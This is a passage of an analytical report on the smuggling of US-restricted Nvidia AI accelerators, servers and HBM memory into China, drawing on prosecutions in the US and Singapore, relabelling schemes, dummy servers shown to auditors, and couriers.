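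RTX 5090 prices suggest that somebody was buying the cards in bulk. By mid-September the cheapest US listings had passed $5,000, compared with a launch price of $1,999, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). The Fox and Lion summary puts the starting price for custom models at $8,500 in late October. However, the memory shortage and the reported end of production would have raised prices even without demand from China. TechRadar also warned that the photographs behind one story, about server builders buying RTX 5090s by the pallet, might be AI-generated.

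The full RTX 5090 is well above the US performance limit, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. The restriction was already in place when Nvidia launched the card, so full versions could never have entered China freely, as the first batches of RTX 4090s did. The Japanese games journalist Kaneko (2026) asks in the headline of *NVIDIAの最上位グラボ「GeForce RTX 5090」高騰の裏で、“AIサーバー用に大量魔改造”が横行か。どこからそんなに手に入れた* where the workshops got so many, but the footage does not show this. If the cards are genuine full versions, most of them probably reached China through diversion. A rebuilt card offers few clues about its route, partly because the conversion separates the processor from its original board and markings.

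### Repairing banned accelerators

Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia accelerators, mainly H100s and older A100s, which the United States had barred from sale to China. One owner had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. The AI chip work grew into a separate company, which handled up to 500 accelerators a month and could test them in a room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $2,800) per repair.

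The repairers spoke anonymously, and their figures are hard to check. Nvidia replied that only the company and its approved partners could properly support the products. That may be true of full technical support, but an independent engineer may still be able to replace a fan or a failed power component. Chinese owners of restricted accelerators have no official repair service, so they have good reason to pay for an unofficial one.

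According to Reuters, the workshops diagnosed faults in circuit boards and memory and replaced broken parts, among other services. On a gaming card, a technician can fix a memory fault by replacing one chip. On an H100, the memory is inside the same package as the processor. A workshop could replace the whole package with one from another broken accelerator, or use the chip's built-in ability to avoid faulty areas of memory. Neither repair involves recovering an HBM stack by separating it from its interposer, and Reuters does not describe anyone doing so.

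### Why graphics memory comes off more easily

The memory chips on a gaming card are finished products in their own protective packages. Their makers design them to withstand the heat of being soldered to a board, and removing one exposes it to roughly the same heat again. An HBM stack, by contrast, is an unfinished part of a larger chip, and its maker expects a packaging house to mount it once, under controlled conditions.

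A memory chip from the RTX 4090's generation has 180 solder balls spaced three quarters of a millimetre apart, nearly 14 times the spacing of HBM bumps. A technician can inspect and correct joints of that size with far less specialised equipment than HBM bumps require. Card makers usually don't put resin under the memory, so little holds the chip in place once the solder melts.

A gaming card's processor is harder to move than a memory chip because it has many more connections. But the workshop moves it as a complete package, with the silicon still attached to its own small substrate, so it handles only the larger joints underneath and leaves the fine ones inside untouched. The equivalent for an accelerator would be moving the whole package to another board with its HBM still attached. A workshop that can do that has shown skill with large, expensive parts, but not that it can separate the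 memory from the package.

The scarce part of a gaming card is the processor. If a memory chip breaks during the move, the workshop can buy another, and it needs new ones anyway when it increases the card's memory capacity. In the reported HBM trade, the memory is both the fragile part and the part buyers want, and they cannot lawfully import a replacement.

The gaming-card trade supports the smugglers' account mainly by making it easier to believe that someone would try to recover HBM and find buyers for the stacks that survived. Shenzhen has experienced technicians, testing equipment and customers who will accept rebuilt hardware without a manufacturer's warranty. Businesses there have also handled delicate electronics in large numbers when the price was high enough. But the trade doesn't show how many stacks survive, because the gaming-card workshops never had to break the kind of joint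 that holds HBM in place.

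## How were AI servers sent to China through other countries?

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore describe much the same method, in which a company outside China orders servers as if for itself or a nearby data centre, takes delivery and sends them on. An AI server is a complete computer, typically with eight accelerators, so the buyer in China doesn't need a workshop to use it. The evidence is stronger than any public evidence about smuggled memory because it includes export records, seized phones and two guilty pleas. Much of this is still allegation, though, and the Singapore charges don't depend on the servers having reached China.

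### How the route works

Nvidia seldom sells its data-centre chips directly to the companies that use them. It relies on what Tom's Hardware calls a "sprawling ecosystem" of distributors, system integrators, cloud providers and regional partners. Firms such as Dell and Super Micro build the chips into servers, which they sell to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries (Fortune, 2025). An order from a little-known reseller in Singapore is therefore not suspicious in itself.

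Diversion adds a false statement and a second shipment to an ordinary sale. The buyer, usually with money from a customer in China, misidentifies the end user, the organisation that will operate the servers. If the seller believes the buyer, it ships the servers without applying for a licence. The buyer then sends them on to China, either itself or through a freight forwarder.

US rules help explain the choice of countries. When BIS extended its processor controls beyond China in October 2023, it left out Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A data centre there could buy H100s without a licence unless its owner was headquartered in China. The worldwide licence requirement of January 2025 was not enforced, so it did not change this. Malaysia also has a large data-centre industry, which makes it easy to believe a claim that the servers will stay there.

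The second shipment does need a licence, because US controls still apply to re-exports. The first also needs one if the exporter knows the goods will continue to China. An order can therefore look lawful on paper but be unlawful from the start because the buyers intend to send the goods to China.

The method isn't confined to Southeast Asia, as the case of South Korea's "Company A" shows. The main cases that turn on routing are these:

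| Case | Alleged route | Goods or money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life (Singapore) | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unclear | Transactions worth US$390 million | Four people and four companies charged |
| ALX Solutions (California) | Singapore and Malaysia | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged in August 2025; no pleas at their first hearing |
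| Janford Realtor (Florida) | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 accelerators exported; two further shipments stopped | Four people charged, one of whom has pleaded guilty |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Thailand | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought from a US supplier | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Liaw and others (New York) | A pass-through company in Southeast Asia | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | Four people charged: one has pleaded guilty, one awaits trial and two are fugitives |

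### The Singapore fraud charges

On 27 February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men, Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming, with fraud by false representation. Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, and Woon was its head of sales. According to the charge sheets, quoted in The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025), Wei and Woon assured a supplier that the servers would not go to anyone "other than the authorised ultimate consignee of end users".

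In March, prosecutors amended the charges to cover both Dell and Super Micro, ThePrint reported. They also told the court that the case involved US$390 million in transactions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

On 2 April 2026 prosecutors also charged Aperia International's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon. By then the police had investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). Three months later prosecutors added a third supplier, Asus, to the case and brought the first charges against companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) dates the alleged fraud from November 2023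 to February 2025. Lim and Woon each faced eight fraud charges over claims that one of three Aperia companies would be the end user. Wei was to receive similar charges on 6 July.

In a separate case, Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other firms. He also allegedly said he was an employee of the company, but the police believe he controlled it. Leasing out servers is an ordinary, lawful business, so it makes a good cover story. To detect a diversion, a supplier would have had to check months later whether the machines were still there.

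The police also allege that Wei put the proceeds into property. They have barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and say that some S$38 million of the money behind it came from crime. At roughly S$1.29 to the US dollar, that is:

38 ÷ 1.29 ≈ US$29 million

This is between 7% and 8% of the US$390 million that prosecutors mentioned in 2025, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same sales. If the allegation is right, one reseller's executive made several times Faraday's extra gross profit of about $8 million in its record quarter.

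Wei's lawyer, Shashi Nathan, called the matter complex in March 2025. No court has yet upheld the charges the police announced. Each fraud charge carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both.

Where the servers ended up is much less clear. They went on to Malaysia, but Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026) reported that this might not have been their final destination. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said in March 2025 that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. According to Singapore Law Watch, the arrests came during a US inquiry into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere. Local media connected the arrests to that inquiry, but Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip had prompted Singapore's investigation and that it was not tied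 directly to US export controls. Neither of the 2026 police statements mentions Nvidia or China.

Charging someone with deceiving Dell probably makes the prosecutors' task easier, because they have to prove that the named company was never going to be the end user but don't have to trace the machines any further. A conviction on these charges would therefore provide little evidence about China's supply.

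### ALX Solutions

The main allegation in the American cases is that the chips went to China. In August 2025 federal agents in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, who ran a small company, ALX Solutions, that they had founded in 2022, shortly after the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips. Prosecutors accuse them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. The chips included Nvidia H100s, Freifeld reported for Reuters.

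The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes how investigators compared ALX's shipping records with its income. ALX sent at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but none of them paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid ALX instead, including one Chinese company that sent $1 million in January 2024.

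Freight forwarders often receive goods for other people, and a parent company may pay for a subsidiary's order, so either fact alone could be innocent. Together they are harder to explain, because they suggest that the listed recipients were not the customers. Investigators also say that the defendants' phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. If the messages are authentic, they matter more than the payments, because they bear on what the two defendants knew. Prosecutors also allege that a shipment in December 2024 carried a false label.

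Geng and Yang entered no pleas at their first hearing. A judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond, and the court scheduled their arraignment for 11 September 2025. Nvidia declined to comment.

### Florida and Thailand

Three months later, prosecutors in Florida announced a similar case involving a front company in Tampa, Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal despite its name. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a Chinese student in Tampa, and Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama.

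Raymond's alleged role was to supply the chips. According to Fortune's (2025) description of the indictment, his company was a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products. With a licensed distributor as its supplier, the group would not have needed to win the trust of a large manufacturer such as Dell.

The indictment covers four shipments. Two took a total of 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two. One contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s, and the other contained 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the group lied about the destination, used fake contracts and never applied for a licence. The group received more than $3.89 million from China. Even if all of that paid for the 400 A100s, it would be only about $9,700 each.

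A Tampa man who used the fake property business has since pleaded guilty to export violations, according to *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 8 December 2026). The plea makes the Florida case firmer than the California one, but it settles only his own guilt. The case against each of the others must rest on its own evidence.

In another case involving Thailand, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring* (2026) says the three "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. Because this describes an attempted purchase, these chips should not be counted among those China received.

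### When the seller's own staff knew

The largest case began the same month, when prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* puts the value of the servers in the billions of dollars, and later reports give about $2.5 billion. The servers allegedly went through what Fortune (2026) calls a sham company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors also say the men used dummy servers to satisfy inspectors after the real ones had left.

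Singapore prosecutors describe Super Micro as a victim that believed its customers, but prosecutors in New York allege that a co-founder and a sales manager at the company knew where the servers were going. If that is true, the false end-user statement was meant to deceive the company's compliance staff and the US government, not the people making the sale. BIS relies heavily on exporters to question their own customers, and this safeguard is weaker when the salespeople already know the true destination.

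Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in March that it was cooperating and that the defendants had acted against its policies.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman who is also a fugitive. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using his companies to hide that his orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia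 chips to China* (2026).

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of the new allegations, but its details deserve some caution because it is an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and of reports by AP and CNBC. In late February 2025 the server maker suspended sales to Megaspeed over compliance concerns. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a message that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

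If prosecutors can authenticate that message, it would be unusually direct evidence, because one of the accused allegedly put in writing that the named customer was not the real one, after the company had refused to deal with the real customer. In most of the other cases, a court has to infer this from payments and routes. Choosing a Japanese buyer would also have attracted less suspicion than using another new firm in Singapore or Malaysia, where Nvidia had already asked Super Micro and Dell to check that customers still had their servers.

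### The inquiries into Megaspeed

Megaspeed itself is not a defendant. It has bought between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells as accelerators), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. That works out at about $34,000 to $35,000 per GPU, a believable price for a data-centre model and its share of a server.

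In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The New York Times made the suspicions about Megaspeed public that October in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. According to a summary of the newspaper's investigation by Cherney of Reuters, Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, and the Singapore police confirmed that they were already looking into suspected breaches of local law.

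Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was leading the criminal investigation into the company. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026), and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's investigation would continue. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. The December indictment appeared to be the first time US law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026).

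Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told The New York Times that it complied fully with US export controls. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with American inspections. It has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Nvidia's position has been less consistent. In October 2025 a spokesman told The New York Times that staff had just visited Megaspeed again, found no diversion and seen "a small commercial cloud". By then Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since attributed the ban to Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes, according to Fortune coverage that Oreskovic cites. It is also odd to describe a company that had reportedly acquired well over 100,000 GPUs as "small",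 unless the spokesman meant only the sites that Nvidia visited.

Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. He said such leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", which Nvidia could hardly control. His description of the supply chain is fair, but Nvidia is not a reliable source on this subject, because it earned a great deal from these sales and Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The US charges do not accuse him or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme.

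### Renting accelerators abroad

Even if all of Megaspeed's customers were Chinese, that would not prove smuggling. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, as other companies rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft. US export controls apply mainly to the movement of goods, so a server that stays in Malaysia is not an export to China. Nvidia made this argument when it described Megaspeed's business as "allowed by U.S. export control rules".

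A data centre whose owner has its headquarters in China still needs a licence for its chips. In May 2025 BIS also warned that a provider may need a licence if it knows that a customer will train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These restrictions don't cover ordinary commercial renting. Some American politicians consider it a loophole, but it differs from lying to a supplier and moving the servers to China.

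The October 2025 report and the December 2026 indictment therefore make different accusations. Using chips in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve Chinese customers may be entirely lawful, but prosecutors allege that other servers were physically sent to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed could have done both, and a working cloud business would have helped hide the shipments by explaining large orders and giving inspectors a real operation to visit.

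A census of GPUs could settle part of this, if the law firm compares the serial numbers it finds with Nvidia's sales records. Repairs and replacements might explain a few hundred missing GPUs, but tens of thousands would be very hard to explain. The census would be less useful for servers that Shao allegedly ordered through other companies, because Nvidia's records would not list them as Megaspeed's. It also would not show who has been renting the machines that are still in place.

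### Servers compared with loose memory

In almost all these schemes, the customer on paper is not the one who pays. The same applies to Sophgo's order to TSMC and to the design firm in the November 2026 reports. A front buying servers must pass for a reseller or a data centre, while one buying HBM needs a chip design and a packaging house, which fewer people can arrange.

The server schemes also involve a different deception. Smugglers have to conceal the destination because no reading of the rules allows an H100 server into China without a licence. The decoy processor is meant to change how the law classifies the product, so an exporter could in theory name the true Chinese recipient.

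Servers are also easier to trace than HBM. One with eight accelerators weighs well over 100 kilograms and needs a crate, a freight forwarder and a customs entry, and its parts carry serial numbers that can be traced to an order. Someone can carry a stack of HBM across a border in a pocket, and a later teardown won't reveal who bought it. This may partly explain why prosecutors have brought several server cases while no public court case concerns smuggled HBM, though the server trade is also older and far larger in value.

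A smuggled server includes HBM already attached to a good processor. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the memory for one accelerator costs up to $32,000, not far below the roughly $34,000 that Megaspeed reportedly paid per GPU. The gap is wider in China, where a diverted server costs more than it did in Singapore. Still, someone who only wanted computing power would have little reason to pay that much for memory and then risk ruining it. Loose stacks make sense mainly for a buyer who already has processors to attach them to, as Huawei's customers reportedly do.

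## How were shipments disguised from manufacturers and inspectors?

A false end-user statement hides where hardware is going, but anyone who opens the crate can still see what it contains, so some smugglers also disguised the hardware. In one American case they allegedly put an invented brand on Nvidia accelerators, and in another they allegedly showed inspectors replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Couriers hid chips in luggage, cars and clothing. The decoy processor is a similar disguise, but it is harder to expose because the package contains what its label describes.

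### A brand that did not exist

On 8 December 2025 the US government announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly funded by more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them.

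The invented brand comes from related cases against two other men. Prosecutors charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to violate export controls. The $160 million figure comes from Hsu's case, and prosecutors did not say that all of those accelerators carried false labels.

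The fullest account is *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement supporting the charge against Yuan. Straw buyers allegedly told sellers that the accelerators were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The goods went to warehouses around New York, where hired workers known as "engineers" covered Nvidia's labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN. Agents found no company or brand of that name. Labels on the outer boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

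The export filings matched the labels on the boxes, describing the goods as adapters that needed no licence. They gave the destination as an air freight site near Toronto's airport. The exporter's address was a co-working space in Colorado where nobody had heard of the company. Agents also found a March 2025 shipping document for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" addressed to a Hong Kong logistics company. Fox concludes that these were Nvidia accelerators because the false description was the same. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on paperwork rather than an inspection of the contents.

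The disguise was meant mainly to get shipments through the paperwork check. Customs officers cannot open every box, so they use the exporter's description to decide which ones to inspect, and a box described as containing adapters is unlikely to attract attention. The labels would help if an officer compared a box with its papers, but they would not fool someone who recognised an H200 baseboard, a large circuit board that carries eight accelerators.

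According to an employee who cooperated with investigators, Yuan said not to put false labels on another shipment because they might look suspicious. The employee removed Nvidia's labels and left the hardware unlabeled.

### How agents found the pallets

A US logistics company exposed the scheme. It was storing the goods for a Chinese logistics company, whose orders listed the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. On 10 May 2025 the US company's representative told investigators that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on their way. The representative also gave them photographs of opened Nvidia boxes. Two days later an undercover agent watched two men changing the labels. One said this was for "export purposes", then said they probably shouldn't discuss it.

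Agents took the hardware away. The people waiting for it did not know that the government was involved and thought the undercover agent had stolen it. They offered $1 million for its return. Investigators valued the hardware at $30.3 million.

The buyers wanted to check that the shipment was complete before paying. Yuan allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them employees of his company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May the inspectors opened the boxes while undercover agents watched. A $1 million payment then arrived in a bank account that the US government had set up. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, but BIS formally detained the whole load. Someone in the buyers' group chat wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

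The inspectors' paperwork may be the best evidence in the case. A label that hides an accelerator from customs also hides it from the buyer, so the group needed a document that connected the false labels with the real contents. The inspectors carried photographs of Nvidia boards under SANDKYAN labels and a list that included 91 H200 baseboards. With eight accelerators on each, that is:

91 × 8 = 728 H200s

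The evidence against Yuan is largely his own translated messages, while the case against Gong depends more on one witness. In *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), another BIS agent reports that a relabeller said Gong had sent him on four or five jobs, lent him a car and paid him in cash or by cheque. He said Gong never told him what the labels were for, but he suspected that "it was not a good thing". Agents had arrested the relabeller for entering the country illegally, so he had a reason to be helpful. However, the undercover agent saw the relabelling in person, so only Gong's part in it depends on this witness.

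Both complaints describe allegations that no court had tested when agents wrote them, and neither includes a response from the accused. In December 2025, Gong and Yuan were in custody. Hsu was free on bond and faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would allow H200 exports to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Wire China noted that many of the smuggled chips were H200s. The change did not help Hsu, who had shipped them without a licence and had already pleaded guilty.

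### Dummy servers for the auditors

A manufacturer or a US official can visit a customer months after a sale and ask to see the machines, which is a harder check to evade. In March 2026, prosecutors accused Super Micro co-founder Liaw, his colleague Chang and the broker Sun of using replicas to prepare for such visits.

According to the Justice Department, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia, identified in the indictment as Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

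That left Company-1 with a great many missing servers to account for. At the $34,000 or so per GPU that Megaspeed reportedly paid, a server with eight of them costs about $272,000:

$2.5 billion ÷ $272,000 ≈ 9,200 servers

The true number depends on the models, but it explains why the defendants would have needed the "thousands" of dummies that prosecutors allege. The dummies were non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. The defendants allegedly displayed some of them in a rented warehouse when Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025.

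*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises the indictment's account of the audits. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began to investigate. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it had bought. If that is true, the conspirators did not trust the replica servers alone to fool a determined auditor.

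Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared them by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras filmed the work, and the Justice Department published stills.

A sticker is poor proof of a machine's identity, since it shows only what somebody attached to the case. Inspectors would have learned far more by switching on a few machines, because only a working accelerator can report its own serial number. It isn't clear whether either set of inspectors believed what they saw. The March announcement also does not explain how the investigation began. The footage is strong evidence that someone staged the machines, but investigators may have already suspected the company when they received it.

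Sun's guilty plea considerably strengthens the dummy-server allegation. He admitted four counts on 8 October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The March indictment had three. The added count is for obstruction of justice, which would fit an attempt to deceive federal inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the details of Sun's agreement with prosecutors are not public and that his sentencing is due on 8 September 2027.

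Sun's admissions do not establish what Liaw knew. Ron Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence.

That month's indictment added messages that bear on what Liaw knew. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, he allegedly wrote to the businessman Sam Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Inquisitr quotes the message from the indictment. Salesmen routinely press for orders, so the message is incriminating only alongside the evidence that Liaw knew where Shao's servers were going.

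Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the accused had deceived the company too. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants. The dummy servers partly support Liang's account. Nobody would build thousands of replicas for an audit if the auditors already knew about the scheme, so at least some compliance staff probably did not know. The replicas don't show how much other managers knew or should have noticed.

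Checks before a sale can avoid this problem because they don't depend on finding the goods later. After prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng and two others over the attempt to send chips through Thailand, Nvidia said that "the would-be smugglers failed to clear our diligence process", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but its statement is consistent with the charges, which describe only an attempted purchase.

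### Chips in luggage and clothing

Couriers who carry the goods by hand avoid both the paperwork and the audit. They declare nothing, so they face a check only if a customs officer decides to search them.

Hardware news sites have covered the resulting seizures for years. In late 2022, Chinese customs officers at Gongbei, the crossing between Macau and Zhuhai, caught a woman with 202 processors and nine iPhones inside a false pregnancy belly. She reportedly said she was five or six months pregnant, but the bump looked too big. Around the same time, smugglers tried to get 70 graphics cards across the border in a consignment of live lobsters. The later finds at Shenzhen Bay, in June 2024 and July 2026, were in car boots, a simpler hiding place with much more room.

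These seizures are solid evidence, since officers had the goods in their hands, but most of them say little about AI chips. The processors were ordinary computer parts that a Chinese company could import lawfully, and the smugglers were probably avoiding tax. Even the 225,000 chips found in July 2026 cannot have been accelerators. If the boot held 500 litres, each chip had about two millilitres of space:

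500,000 ml ÷ 225,000 ≈ 2.2 ml

That is far too little for an H100 module, though it doesn't show what the chips were. Mainland customs also has no reason to enforce American export controls. Officers at Gongbei look for unpaid tax, so a courier who declared an H100 and paid the tax would have satisfied Chinese customs.

Couriers themselves have given better evidence that they carried restricted accelerators. In July 2024 Raffaele Huang of The Wall Street Journal reported that a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore had taken six advanced Nvidia chips home in his suitcase the previous autumn. Each was about the size of a handheld games console, and nobody at the airport questioned him. He received $100 a chip, a tiny fraction of what they were worth. The story is known only because he told a reporter, and no seizure or court record supports it. It still seems credible, because the fee was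 small and the student had little reason to invent it.

Couriers cannot easily supply a large data centre. Moving the 728 H200s that agents found on baseboards in New Jersey would take about 121 trips like the student's. South Korea's "Company A" organised well over a hundred flights in three years, but the servers in the Super Micro case moved far faster by ordinary freight.

Memory suits this method much better. Each H200 has six stacks of HBM, so 728 of them contain 4,368. With an area of about 110 square millimetres and a height of about three quarters of a millimetre, the bare stacks would take up:

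4,368 × 110 × 0.75 ≈ 360,000 cubic millimetres, or 0.36 litres

The memory chips would need protective packing, and in the route reported in November 2026 they cross the border still attached to decoy processors. The real load would therefore be several times larger than the chips alone, but it would still fit in a suitcase. This makes the reported use of luggage and car boots more believable for memory than it would be for servers.

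### Why a decoy package is harder to expose

The disguises differ in what was false about the goods, and therefore in what an inspector would have to notice:

| Disguise | What was false | Check it had to pass | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled accelerators | Brand and description | Export papers, and perhaps a look at the box | Warehouse operator and undercover agent |
| Dummy servers | The machines on display | Audit on site | Not public, but cameras filmed the staging |
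| Chips in luggage, clothing and cars | Nothing declared | An officer's decision to search | Border searches, and a courier who spoke to a reporter |
| Decoy processor with HBM | The purpose of the processor | Classification as a processor | An analyst firm's allegation, then smugglers' own accounts |

An officer who knows the hardware and opens a box of SANDKYAN adapters will find Nvidia accelerators, but a box of decoy packages will contain the processors with attached memory that its shipping papers describe. An X-ray would show the same parts as the datasheet, the serial numbers can be genuine, and the company that designed the chip can really exist. Nothing in the box reveals the smuggler's plan to take the package apart later.

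This is true only if the decoy works and was built normally. A laboratory could have found the weak solder that SemiAnalysis suspected in Faraday's packages without knowing anything about the buyer. If the chips were "non-functional", as SemiAnalysis later wrote, they would be even easier to detect, because an inspector could test the processor by powering it on, as with a dummy server. Only a package with a slow but working die would pass inspection, and it would also be easier to defend legally.

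The price might expose a working decoy. If a package has six stacks at $600 each, the middle assumption used earlier for HBM3E, the memory alone costs $3,600, and it is attached to a processor that hardly anyone would buy. The true price would look odd on an invoice, so the exporter may have to declare the price of an ordinary weak chip, which would be false even if the product description were accurate. But an officer would have to know what such a chip should cost, and a new design from a small firm has no market price for comparison.

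Visiting the customer would be a better test. Someone who bought thousands of processors to use should be able to show a few of them running, whereas the Shenzhen workshops reportedly throw the processors away. Super Micro and the Commerce Department had a warehouse outside China to visit, but the buyer of a decoy is in China, where US officials need the government's cooperation to inspect anything. They also have little reason to ask for it when the export apparently needs no licence.

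Decoy packages would also give fewer outsiders a reason to be suspicious. The New Jersey warehouse operator saw strangers working on Nvidia boxes, and the man who changed the labels had watched videos about export restrictions. Workers who join HBM to a processor at a packaging house are doing their normal job, and only the person who orders the memory, the buyer and the workshop staff have to know the rest of the plan. Customs officers could therefore miss a large trade in decoys as easily as a small one, so the lack of any publicly reported seizure of a decoy package is poor evidence of how common the method is.

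## How much controlled hardware reached China?

Estimates of the AI accelerators smuggled into China by the end of 2025 centre on the equivalent of about 450,000 to 660,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, with a plausible range from under 200,000 to 1.6 million. Only about 2,000 chips can be confidently counted from guilty pleas to date. The rest of the estimated total is based on press interviews, online advertisements, charges not yet tested in court and assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Nobody has published an estimate of how much HBM reached China after the December 2024 rule, either by itself or with a decoy processor.

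### Counting sellers

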